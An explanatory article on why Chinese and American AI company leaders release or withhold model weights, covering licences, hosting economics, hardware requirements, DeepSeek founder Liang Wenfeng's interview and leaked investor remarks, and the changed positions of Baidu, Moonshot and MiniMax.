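# How Chinese and American AI leaders justify open or closed model weights

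## What model weights are and what releasing them involves

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence system learns in training. A company can publish a model's weights, so that anyone can download and run it, or keep them on its own servers and sell access. By 2026 the industry had split over this choice, partly along national lines. Most leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, publish the weights of strong models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their strongest models. Meta, which helped popularize releasing weights with its Llama models in 2023, now publishes the weights of some models and withholds others. Leaders of these companies have explained their reasons in essays and interviews, and some have changed their positions.

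A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and its rivals, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares them to billions or trillions of dials that an algorithm turns until the system can predict text and eventually write it. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, distinguishes the weights from the architecture, which is the plan of the calculation, and the inference code, which is the program that carries it out. A competent engineer can rewrite the code from a good description, but the only way to get the weights without a copy is to repeat the training, with all the chips and data that requires. Whoever has a copy of the weights therefore has the model for most purposes.

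### Renting a model and downloading one

Most people who use a closed model reach it through an app, and most businesses through an API, a paid connection that lets their software send requests to a model on the provider's servers. The provider receives every request and can refuse some, close an account, raise the price, or replace the model with a newer one. Some providers also sell fine-tuning, further training that changes how a model behaves, but the altered model stays on the provider's servers.

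Once a user downloads the weights, the provider is no longer involved in any of this. The user can run the model on private machines and keep all text there, which People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls crucial for users with strict privacy requirements. The user can also fine-tune the model without asking the provider. The Chinese screen maker BOE built a model for its factories from domestic open-weight models and its own production data. AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapted Alibaba's Qwen to the languages of Southeast Asia. Developers had derived more than 170,000 models from Qwen by the end of 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), which summarises a report from Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. Users can also change behaviour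 that the developer put in on purpose, such as a refusal to help with certain requests.

A third use is resale. Third-party hosts run someone else's open-weight model on their own hardware and sell access, usually through an API that looks to customers much like the original developer's. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven hosts that offered the model on the day of its release in October 2026: Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius, OpenRouter and Together AI. Hosts compete with the developer for customers, but they also serve customers the developer cannot. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. It published the weights on 27 July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that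 releasing weights lets a company draw on "all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in".

A host's cost of running a model depends on software as well as weights. In October 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its own models. The release contains no model, but Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, rate it one of the bigger open releases of recent months. They expect hosts to adopt it quickly, and either the price of running DeepSeek's models to fall or the hosts' margins to rise.

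A developer cannot recall model weights after releasing them. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the provider can change the model for every user the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can delete the file from its page and publish a corrected version, but the old copies still work on computers it does not know about, and their users may prefer the flawed version. Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma, its open-weight model family, reserved a right to restrict use remotely, but Google cannot restrict a copy running on a machine with no internet connection.

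Withholding weights does not fully prevent others from copying a model's abilities either. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's outputs so that it gains some of the other model's abilities. The developer needs only those outputs, which anyone with an API account can collect. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Distillation also works on open models, and American and Chinese developers use it on each other's models. Brand and Lambert note that Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train its Nemotron models.

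### Open weights and open-source AI

Chinese and American leaders often say "open source" when they mean that people can download the weights. People's Daily says that for AI models the phrase primarily refers to open weights. Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) used the term for the gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025, although they were open-weight models that did not meet the stricter standard for open source.

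That standard, the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, version 1.0, starts from four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms possible, a developer must release three things: the weights; the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered the data; and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data it has no right to share, but it must describe all the training data, including where it came from and how it was selected and labelled, and list the data that others can get publicly or buy.

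Hardly any well-known model meets a full standard for openness. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe. The models that do meet a full standard come mostly from research groups, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and Pythia from EleutherAI. Nvidia publishes most, but not all, of Nemotron's training data.

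Somebody with only the weights can run and change a model but cannot find out what went into it. In Krywko's article, James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, therefore advised organisations to be careful with models whose origins they cannot examine. A company that publishes weights but keeps its data and training methods private gives competitors a finished product without the means of making the next one.

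### Licences

Developers release weights under a licence, which sets the legal terms for using them. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) divides current licences into permissive and custom. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which were first used for software, let anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute the model as long as they keep the licence notice. DeepSeek uses MIT, while Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 use Apache 2.0.

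Custom licences add conditions, the most important of which concern money. The licences for Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open both require a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model once they pass a threshold of $20 million. This clause is clearly meant for third-party hosts. MiniMax, a Shanghai company, sets its threshold for the M3 model at $20 million a year. The licence for GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), calls for a security review above $10 billion. Other clauses require a credit on the product, such as "Built with Llama", or forbid particular uses. Non-commercial licences are older and stricter. Meta attached one to the first LLaMA in 2023, allowing only research use.

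A model released under such conditions is not open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition, even if its maker published all the data, because some users need permission. It is less clear how binding the conditions are. Lambert says that the branding rules have largely not been followed and that few of these terms have been tested in court.

In the summer of 2026, more than four-fifths of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters had fairly permissive licences, according to *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face figures by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体. "Fairly permissive" here means that businesses may adapt the model and deploy it commercially, which some custom licences would also allow. Minor releases count as much as Kimi K3 in this figure. Several of the strongest Chinese models are now under custom licences, including GLM-5.3, although its predecessor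 GLM-5.2 was under the MIT licence.

### Who can run a trillion parameters

Permission to run a model is of little use without a machine that can hold it. Take a model with one trillion parameters, a size that the largest open models have now passed. (Parameters and weights are, near enough, the same thing, and companies state the size of a model by counting them.) If each parameter takes up 8 bits, which is one byte, then the weights need

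1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1,000 gigabytes, or one terabyte.

Engineers can round each number to 4 bits, which leaves 16 possible values instead of 256. This shrinks the model to 500 gigabytes but makes it a little less accurate. Running the model takes some additional memory for the text it is processing.

An ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, has 80, so the 8-bit version needs thirteen of them and the 4-bit version needs seven. A standard server with eight H100s can therefore hold only the 4-bit version. Hardware on this scale is equipment for a company, a university or a government department. Kimi K3 is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), and takes up 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits.

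A home user can just about run a very large model. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Meta runs it on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, which fits in the combined 1,024 gigabytes. The speed is tolerable because the model has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters, here 42 billion, for each token (a word or piece of a word). All 816 billion must still be in memory, but the machine has to read only 42 gigabytes per token. The Mac reads memory at 1.2 terabytes per second, so this takes about 0.035 seconds. If the model needed every parameter for every token, each token would take nearly 0.7 seconds, and a page of text would take several minutes.

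Few people download the largest models. The financial news site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) reported that, among models of known size on Hugging Face, those below one billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those above 100 billion for 1%. Small models are much better than they were. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, needs under 14 gigabytes when each weight is stored in 4 bits. But small models are still behind. According to Mozilla, the best model for a single graphics chip scores 23 points below the top score on a widely used index of capability, and the best for a single server scores 10 points below it. When Mozilla and the research firm SlashData asked about 1,400 developers what made open models hard to use, 27% named the cost of infrastructure, the most common answer.

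Anyone may download the largest open-weight models, but only a few thousand well-equipped organisations, at a guess, can run them at useful speed. Everyone else rents them from a host. Release gives ordinary users several hosts to choose from, and no single host can withdraw the model.

### Who releases what

Chinese and American companies both release weights, but they differ more in which models they release. Moonshot put its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face at the start of November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), and describes it as its most capable open-weight model in the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The big American laboratories tend to keep a stronger model closed. Google releases the weights of Gemma but not Gemini. Meta has returned to open weights, first with the smaller Muse Glimmer (Constellation Research, *Meta releases open weight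 Muse Glimmer model*) and then with Muse Spark Open, but it keeps the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). OpenAI's own list of releases from July to early November 2026 includes no open-weight model. This pattern fits smaller American firms less well, since Reflection and Thinking Machines Lab both published large models in 2026.

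All the leaders in the table founded or co-founded their companies, except Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Reported release dates for GLM-5.3 range from August to early September; the later date comes from Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models. The table lists Alibaba's largest model as a promise, which the company made in July. The Baidu entry dates from 2025, and the company's practice may have changed since.

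| Company | Leader | What it releases, late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | V4.1-Flash-1017, 552 billion parameters, MIT licence | Brand and Lambert |
| Alibaba | Joe Tsai | Qwen3.8-27B; weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 promised | 凤凰网; Xinhua |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin | Kimi K3.1 Pro | TechNode |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Tang Jie, Zhang Peng | GLM-5.3, under its own licence | Interconnects |
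| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | M3, custom licence | Lambert |
| Baidu | Robin Li | ERNIE 4.5 family, Apache 2.0 (June 2025) | – |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | gpt-oss (August 2025), Apache 2.0; GPT-6 models closed | Hugging Face; OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | No weights; Claude closed | Lambert |
| Google | Demis Hassabis | Gemma 4, Apache 2.0; Gemini closed | Lambert |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Muse Spark Open, custom licence; Muse Glimmer, Apache 2.0; Muse Wonder closed | Meta; Constellation Research; Kitson |
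| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | Nemotron 3.5 Super, with most of its training data; Nemotron 3 Ultra, 561 billion parameters | Brand and Lambert; 华尔街见闻 |

Leaders who support the right to release model weights and those who oppose it disagree on three questions. The first is whether releasing a model that nobody can recall gives criminals or hostile states anything they could not already get, given that the best open models trail the closed ones by only a few months. The second is whether a developer can recover the very high cost of training such a model if any hosting company can offer it at a lower price. The third is who benefits. Release may favour users who get a capable model cheaply, rivals who learn from it, or the country whose models the rest of the world builds on, and the leaders disagree about which of these matters most.

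## Liang Wenfeng's case for releasing DeepSeek's best models

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has given the fullest argument of any Chinese AI leader for releasing a company's best weights. He rarely speaks in public, so the argument comes almost entirely from a July 2024 interview with Waves (An Yong), an offshoot of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, and a closed meeting with investors in May 2026. A transcript of the meeting leaked that July.

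### The 2024 interview

DeepSeek was then a small laboratory in Hangzhou, funded entirely by Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer. In May 2024 it had released V2, an open-weight model that cost 1 yuan per million tokens to run, about one-seventieth as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of the interview. Part of the saving came from multi-head latent attention, a new design that cut the memory a model uses while processing text to 5–13% of the usual amount. DeepSeek had published the design along with the model, and the interviewer asked what would protect a company that gave away its inventions.

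Liang argued that "moats created by closed source are temporary", since others were catching up with OpenAI even though it kept its models closed. He saw DeepSeek's lasting advantage in its team, whose know-how and culture of invention others could not get by downloading a model. He thought the company lost nothing by publishing, and that engineers enjoy seeing others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said it earns a company respect and helps it attract people.

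A temporary advantage can still be worth having. Liang said in the same interview that Nvidia's chips contain no technological secrets in theory, but that Nvidia keeps a large advantage because rivals need so long to build a team and catch up with the next generation. In 2026 he told investors that time would be the second most important difference between AI companies, after cost, and that even a few months mattered. If so, a company gains an advantage by keeping its weights private for those months. His argument is stronger as a bet that DeepSeek's team will have the next model ready before the head start on the current one would have run out anyway. That bet depends on the team staying together, which became a theme of the investor meeting.

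He also conflated publishing methods with releasing weights. The praise for V2 that Waves collected was mostly for the paper. The chief analyst of the research firm SemiAnalysis thought it might be the best of the year, and Andrew Carr, formerly of OpenAI, used its training setup for his own models. A company could earn that respect by publishing its methods and keeping its weights closed. The weights matter more to another part of Liang's plan, in which DeepSeek does the research and other companies build products on its models. When Waves pointed out that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had both moved from open to closed, he replied, "We will not change to closed source," and said that a strong technical ecosystem had to come first.

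Liang justified this by arguing that China should contribute to technology instead of taking a free ride. For thirty years, he said, Chinese companies had waited for better hardware and software to arrive from abroad and had made their money on applications. He thought the real gap between Chinese and American AI was the difference between imitation and originality, not the year or two that people often cite, and that a country that only imitates will always follow. He attributed Nvidia's lead to a Western community of engineers and companies who can see the next generation of technology coming. Chinese chip projects struggled, he thought, because they had no such community and got their information second-hand.

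This is a good reason for a Chinese laboratory to publish, since a community of engineers needs something to work on together. Liang did not present it as a reason to want Chinese models to beat American ones, and it is not obviously one. By 2026 he had changed his diagnosis, telling the investors that the only gap with the United States was in resources. He said DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of it newly delivered. He also said that researchers in China were as able as those who had gone abroad, but had fewer chances to run experiments.

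### The leaked transcript

李 and 温 (2026) obtained a copy of the transcript in July and reported on it for the newspaper National Business Daily in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*. An institution that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed to the newspaper that the meeting took place in May and that the contents were genuine. Liang spoke for two and a half hours and then took questions for about an hour. DeepSeek did not officially confirm the document, Feng (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post.

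The published versions differ in small ways. An early collection of 52 remarks, elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), came with a warning that some wording might differ slightly from the original. The best-known discrepancy concerns Zhipu (now Z.ai). Liang said that Zhipu also releases its models but that its openness is different from DeepSeek's. In 李 and 温's version he said that it feels "forced" (被迫), while in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) it feels "chased" (被追). The second characters of the two words look alike, and he went on to say that openness was not what Zhipu really intended, so "forced" is almost certainly right. At least one copy in circulation replaces the company's name with asterisks.

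Liang said that openness was DeepSeek's real intention. He offered no evidence about Zhipu's motives. According to 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), he also said that he would gladly help rivals, including Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, and that if they could not reproduce DeepSeek's work he would tell them how.

Liang was speaking to investors he was raising money from, so he had a strong reason to assure them that free weights would not cost them revenue. But he did not intend his remarks for publication. He was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round and postponed plans for a stock-market listing, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the minutes.

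### Vision, restraint and monopoly

When asked, in effect, why DeepSeek insists on openness, Liang began with what he called the company's vision. It is unwritten and amounts to goodwill towards the world and a wish to make something useful and affordable. He said that this vision requires openness, and that without the vision he could not organise his staff, who have no performance targets and choose their own work for about half their time. He recalled that DeepSeek at first priced one model high for fear of too much demand. When he cut the price to a quarter of that, people cheered in the company's group chat.

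Liang returned to his 2024 argument about the team, telling the investors that DeepSeek's one non-negotiable interest was keeping it stable. If nobody left, he said, the company would certainly achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can. In his view, openness gives employees a sense of achievement and holds the company together. He may well be right about his own staff, but he also said that the latest funding round had greatly reduced the risk of people leaving, because employees now held valuable share options. Money therefore also helps keep the team together, and closed laboratories can offer that too.

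Liang called the company's strategy restraint (克制). He suggested that AI might one day account for 10% of humanity's GDP. A traditional software company had a market of perhaps a few billion dollars a year, so giving its product away would leave it with little. In his view, the AI market is so much larger that a small share is plenty, and no single company can keep all of it. He called it an objective law that any company that tried would be eliminated. He described a bidding war in which a company that wants 5% of world GDP loses to one content with 1%, which then loses to one content with 0.1%, until the share is too small for a company to survive on. OpenAI, he said, started out believing that it could monopolise AI and has since faced one challenger after another.

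The bidding war is ordinary price competition, which favours companies that charge little, whether or not they release their weights. In 2024 ByteDance, which Liang used in the meeting as his example of a closed developer, matched DeepSeek's price for V2 within days. The law is also less reliable than he made it sound. Nvidia has kept very high margins for years, even though many companies have tried to take them away.

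Liang said in passing that a company needs a mechanism to ensure that what it can gain is limited. Open weights could be such a mechanism. If DeepSeek raised its prices too far, other companies could run the same model and charge less, so customers would not have to trust DeepSeek to keep its prices low. This is an interpretation, since Liang did not spell it out, but it is the best reason in the transcript for DeepSeek to limit itself through open weights and not just low prices.

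Liang was less consistent about what openness costs. In 2024 he said that it cost nothing. In 2026 he described it as giving up profit for the benefit of staff and society, but also said that it had not reduced DeepSeek's revenue. All three statements can be true only if he gave up profit that he would not have tried to make anyway.

### The strongest models

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek would keep releasing models and that its strongest ones would probably be open as well. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) also called this "likely". This is a softer commitment than the flat promise of 2024. He said he saw no necessary benefit in closing a model, and asked what ByteDance had gained from it.

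Liang also said that DeepSeek releases the same model it runs in its own service, not a weaker version. This matters because a company can easily look generous by releasing last year's model and keeping its best. Outsiders cannot fully check the claim because they see only the answers that DeepSeek's servers return.

Liang cited the consumer market in 2025 as evidence that release does no harm. People had asked him whether Tencent would take all of DeepSeek's users, since it had enormous traffic and could run DeepSeek's model in its own apps, but it did not. However, Liang described those users as purely a cost, said DeepSeek served them cheaply in case they proved useful one day, and said that at one point he had not much wanted to keep them. Losing them would not have hurt revenue, so investors can learn little from the episode about paying customers.

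Two of Liang's other statements also imply a benefit to closing, though he claims to see none. He said demand barely responds to price in DeepSeek's range, so if he doubled the price, people would use about as many tokens and income would nearly double. He also said openness would hurt a company that wanted very high margins. Closing would therefore leave DeepSeek free to charge much more, but Liang doesn't count this as a benefit because he has already decided not to do it.

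### Ten months and six times

Liang said DeepSeek sets its API prices so that equipment bought on the market pays for itself in ten months. He equated this with about six times profit and said that openness does not affect the business at that level, because third parties have higher costs and cannot make money running DeepSeek's model at DeepSeek's price. If he wanted a hundred times profit, openness would hurt the business, because a host with perhaps twenty times DeepSeek's costs could still charge less.

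He did not explain how ten months turns into six times. The likeliest reconstruction uses the working life of the machines. Liang said later in the meeting that a buyer can write off Nvidia chips over five years. If a machine earns back its purchase price every ten months for five years, it earns it back

60 months ÷ 10 months = 6 times.

Strictly, the machine brings in revenue of six times its price, which leaves a profit of five times its price after subtracting the purchase. For Huawei's chips, which he would write off over three years at most, the same calculation gives revenue of 3.6 times the price.

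An older figure is close to this. In February 2025 DeepSeek reported a profit of 545% on the cost of serving R1, the model that had made it famous a month earlier. ChinaTalk recalled that this meant income of $562,027 a day, or $6.45 for every dollar of cost. The income was theoretical, because DeepSeek had priced every token at R1's full rate although it served many of them free. Still, the figure suggests that "six times" had some basis in fact.

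Liang did not say whether his ten-month payback period is based on all income or on income after electricity and wages. If it is based on all income, those costs have to come out of the six times its price that the equipment would bring in. Idle time matters more, because equipment that does half the work he assumed takes twenty months to pay for itself and brings in three times its price. Some idle time is hard to avoid when customers mostly work in the daytime.

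How well the price protects DeepSeek depends on how much less efficient the hosts are. Suppose a host charges the same price as DeepSeek but needs several times as much equipment to serve the same number of tokens. Excluding power and staff costs, its results would be as follows.

| Host's equipment cost, relative to DeepSeek's | Months to recover it | Income over five years, as a multiple of that cost | Income over three years |
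|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 10 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 2 times | 20 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 times | 30 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 40 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 6 times | 60 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 20 times | 200 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A host loses money wherever the multiple is below one. So Liang's statement that third parties have nothing to gain is true of a host with six times DeepSeek's costs, and of one with four times its costs if the machines last only three years. It is false for a host with twice DeepSeek's costs, which could charge a third less than DeepSeek and still, over five years, take in double what it spent on equipment. Liang put Alibaba's and Tencent's costs at several times DeepSeek's. That could mean three times or eight, and whether his statement is true of them depends on the actual figure.

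Liang's reasoning holds for a hundredfold markup. If DeepSeek charged 100 for a service that cost it 1, another company that hosted the model at a cost of 20 could charge 50 and make a profit of 30.

### Would the hosts stay inefficient?

Liang expected the gap in costs to last because running a model cheaply takes a great deal of organised work, even though the principles are no secret. He said that a small start-up lacks the people for this work and that a large company finds it hard to organise them. He described a company of DeepSeek's size as being at the "sweet point", using the English phrase.

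Yet Liang also said that he hoped others would run DeepSeek's models well and that DeepSeek would help them. His only worry, he said, was that they would get details wrong or spend too much. The more DeepSeek helps them, the less its own price protects it. By publishing its serving software, DeepInfer, it gave away part of the advantage his pricing argument depends on. He expected the six to fall to four or three in time, and at three, a host with twice DeepSeek's costs would still make a profit over five years.

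A host may also sell at a loss. When the large Chinese companies followed DeepSeek's price cut in 2024, Liang told Waves that their costs were much higher than DeepSeek's and that he had not expected anyone to match its price at a loss. He said they were burning money on subsidies, as companies had in the internet era. ByteDance or Alibaba could also host DeepSeek's model at a loss if it brought customers to their other services.

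On 16 August 2026, three months after the meeting, DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Pro, its larger model, from $0.87 per million output tokens to $3.96 at peak hours and $1.98 at other times, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. If the old price followed the ten-month rule and costs stayed the same, the equipment would pay for itself in 2.2 months at the peak price and 4.4 months at the off-peak price, and Liang's six times would become about 27 times and 14 times, respectively. By his reasoning, hosts with ten times DeepSeek's costs could now enter the market.

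Liang's claim about demand held up fairly well after the price rise. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that DeepSeek's annualised revenue rose from $500 million in August to $1 billion in September. Usage was already growing, so the price rise explains only part of the increase, but customers did not leave in large numbers.

His claim about hosts is harder to judge. *DeepSeek Moves to Peak/Off-Peak Billing* (2026), a notice from APIYI, which resells access to models, describes DeepSeek's models as more expensive on Alibaba Cloud and on BytePlus, ByteDance's international cloud service, than from DeepSeek itself. That fits his view that large companies cannot match his costs, but it is only one reseller's notice, and cloud companies may set high prices for reasons other than their costs.

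A simpler explanation for the lack of undercutting is that everyone was short of chips. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Introduces Peak-Hour Pricing That Quadruples Current Levels* reported that DeepSeek said it was changing its prices "to allocate resources more reasonably". Tencent Cloud had already raised its fees twice that year and Zhipu three times, according to Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*. A shortage weakens the argument that open weights keep a company's prices low, because other hosts can take its customers only if they have spare computing power. DeepSeek still charged less than its rivals. Moonshot charged $15 for the same number of output tokens from Kimi K3, and Anthropic charged $50 for them from Fable 5.

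### Who pays for training?

Liang's ten-month figure covers the cost of the machines that answer customers' requests, but not the cost of making the model, which a company that only hosts the model never has to pay. For many laboratories, that cost is the larger expense.

The condition is easy to write down. Suppose a laboratory spends S on serving its models and T on training and research, and charges m times its serving cost. It breaks even when

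m × S = S + T, or m = 1 + T/S.

A laboratory that spends twice as much on training as on serving must charge three times its serving cost to break even, and one that spends ten times as much must charge eleven times. A host has only the serving cost to cover, so it can undercut the laboratory whenever that cost is below the laboratory's break-even price. If hosts' serving costs are six times DeepSeek's, an open laboratory as efficient as DeepSeek can spend up to five times its serving budget on training before hosts can undercut it, but that limit falls to twice its serving budget if hosts' costs are only three times DeepSeek's.

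A laboratory with more customers can spread the same training cost over more tokens. Liang told the investors that with about $1 billion in annual sales, DeepSeek could probably cover all its expenses, including research. Sacra estimates that DeepSeek reached that rate in September, though only after the price rise.

But DeepSeek's training was funded by High-Flyer and then by a funding round, rather than by sales. Jiemian News (界面新闻) reported that the round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including about 20 billion yuan from Liang himself. At prices six times equipment cost, $1 billion in annual sales would leave about $830 million a year after that cost. DeepSeek would need nearly nine years of such sales to match the round.

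Liang said that even if DeepSeek spent the whole 50 billion yuan, it could not afford to train a model of the size he attributed to the American leaders, with about 800 billion parameters in use for each token. For now, he said, it would get the most out of models about a tenth as large and accept that it was behind. Training smaller models makes the moderate margin workable, but it also means that his argument does not carry over easily to a laboratory like OpenAI or Anthropic, which trains at the frontier and has to earn the money back. Liang more or less granted this when he said that openness would hurt a company that wanted a hundredfold profit. He attributed such a margin to wanting too much, but a company with a very large training bill might need a high margin just to break even.

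### Danger

In the transcript of his talk and answers, Liang never mentioned danger, including what criminals or hostile states might do with a model that DeepSeek cannot take back. ChinaTalk also observed that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. The closest he came was in answering a question about hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. He called it a product problem that DeepSeek would get to but did not consider a priority.

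This is weak evidence of his views on misuse, because nobody asked him about it, an investor meeting is mostly about money, and the transcript has gaps where the sound failed. But he did talk at length about where the technology was going. He expected models to learn continuously, then to develop their own successors, and finally to work in the physical world as robots. He told the same audience that his strongest models would probably be open, but he did not say whether he would publish the weights of a model that could build the next one. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December 2026 that keeps the open-weight route but requires an internal ethics committee to approve the release of its most capable models.

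## Why other Chinese founders say they release weights

Several of the Chinese companies that now release weights kept them private in 2024. Two of their leaders, Robin Li, founder of the search company Baidu, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, argued at the time that this was right and changed their minds only after DeepSeek's success. Liang had worked out his reasons for releasing weights before DeepSeek was famous. Some of the reasons that they and others now give apply only if a company releases its best model, while others would also apply to a much weaker one.

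### The case against release in 2024

On 11 April 2024, Li (in Chinese, Li Yanhong) told Baidu's staff that open models had little point and that the best models in both China and the United States were closed. His main argument was that "being closed source allows us to make money", in the translation by TechNode (2024), and that only a company that makes money can pay for computing power and talented people.

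He also thought that open models lack open-source software's main strength, improvement by outsiders. Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong's internal speech revealed* has him alluding to a Chinese saying that a fire burns high when everyone brings firewood. A stranger who finds a fault in Linux can read the code and submit a fix, but nobody can read a model's weights and see which number is wrong. *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu’s Li Says* (Liu, 2024) reports that Li gave Llama as an example, saying that Meta encouraged people to contribute code and data but was still the main developer.

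Li's argument about cost was weaker. He said a closed model must be cheaper to run and quicker to answer than an equally able open one. He may have been comparing a large provider that keeps its machines busy all day with a company that downloads a model and leaves its own machines idle at night. But a third-party host can have the same advantage of size. DeepSeek released its very cheap V2 a month after the speech, and Baidu was among the companies that responded in the price war that followed, according to KrASIA's *Forget the price wars* (2025).

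Li conceded at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2024 that open models were useful in academic research and teaching (Sina Technology, 2024). In a closed-door talk that September, he still called them too inefficient (Sun, 2024).

Yang had made a similar case to Tencent News on 29 February 2024. In the English translation, *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*, he called it a fact that open models were behind closed ones and said the gap did not look temporary. He argued that contributors to open models often had no computing power to test their ideas, while closed companies attracted talent and capital. He therefore thought it "most likely unreasonable" for a company with a leading model to release its weights. He expected companies that were behind to release theirs, because he thought their models were worth nothing anyway.

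Yang had another reason to stay closed, though he did not present it as one. He believed that AI products would eventually improve mostly by learning from their users. A company learns less from users who run its model elsewhere. In an interview with Overseas Unicorn in the same collection, he compared two image generators. Midjourney runs its model on its own servers and can see which pictures people choose. Stable Diffusion is an open model, and Yang thought having such dispersed users put it in an awkward position.

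### Three changes of mind

MiniMax changed first, releasing the weights of its MiniMax-01 models on 15 January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 five days later, so the worldwide reaction to R1 cannot explain the decision. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said that if the company could start over, "we would have gone open source on day one". Yan also rejected the belief that more users make a model improve faster, which had given Yang a reason to stay closed. He told an interviewer that the Chinese industry was badly mistaken to believe this and that companies were wasting enormous sums on buying traffic. KrASIA reported the two remarks separately, but they are consistent, because a developer loses little by letting people run its model elsewhere if their data would do little to improve it. A lack of users doesn't explain Yan's view, since MiniMax's Talkie app reportedly had nearly 30 million a month.

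Li's reversal was the most public. On an earnings call on 18 February 2025, an analyst asked why Baidu was going to release Ernie 4.5, which Li described as its best model ever. Li answered that "one thing we learned from DeepSeek" was that "open sourcing the best models can greatly help adoption". He said that people try an open model out of curiosity and some go on to use it. *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5* (Li Dan, 2025) reports that he also said the decision reflected Baidu's confidence in its technological leadership.

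The confidence is hard to take at face value, because Baidu looked much like the laggard that Yang had expected to release its weights. It had been the first large Chinese technology company to launch a chatbot modelled on ChatGPT, but ByteDance and Moonshot had overtaken it in popularity, and developers paid more attention to Qwen and DeepSeek. Fortune (2025) reported that by March Baidu had built DeepSeek's R1 into its search engine and made its chatbot free.

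Li's lesson from DeepSeek was about adoption. He did not say that he had been wrong about money, and DeepSeek's example could not have shown that he was, because a hedge fund had paid for its research. Baidu could also profit from adoption without charging for the model. A company that rents out computers can gain from a popular free model as long as enough of the model's users rent from it. In the last quarter of 2024, Baidu's AI cloud business grew by 26%, while its revenue from online marketing fell by 7%.

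Li spoke of releasing the *best* models, and his argument does depend on quality. Anyone could already download R1 in February 2025, so an old version of Ernie would have aroused little curiosity. But a model only has to be better than the other free models to attract people. A company far ahead of those models could attract just as many people with its second-best model, while a company that is level with them or behind has to release its best. This largely explains why Chinese companies released stronger models after DeepSeek did.

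Moonshot, too, kept its Kimi models closed at first and began releasing weights after DeepSeek's rise, according to The Wire China (2025). It released Kimi K2 in July 2025. In the South China Morning Post's *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*, Chen attributed the launch to a general industry move towards efficiency and wider adoption, and to Moonshot's wish to stay ahead of rivals such as DeepSeek.

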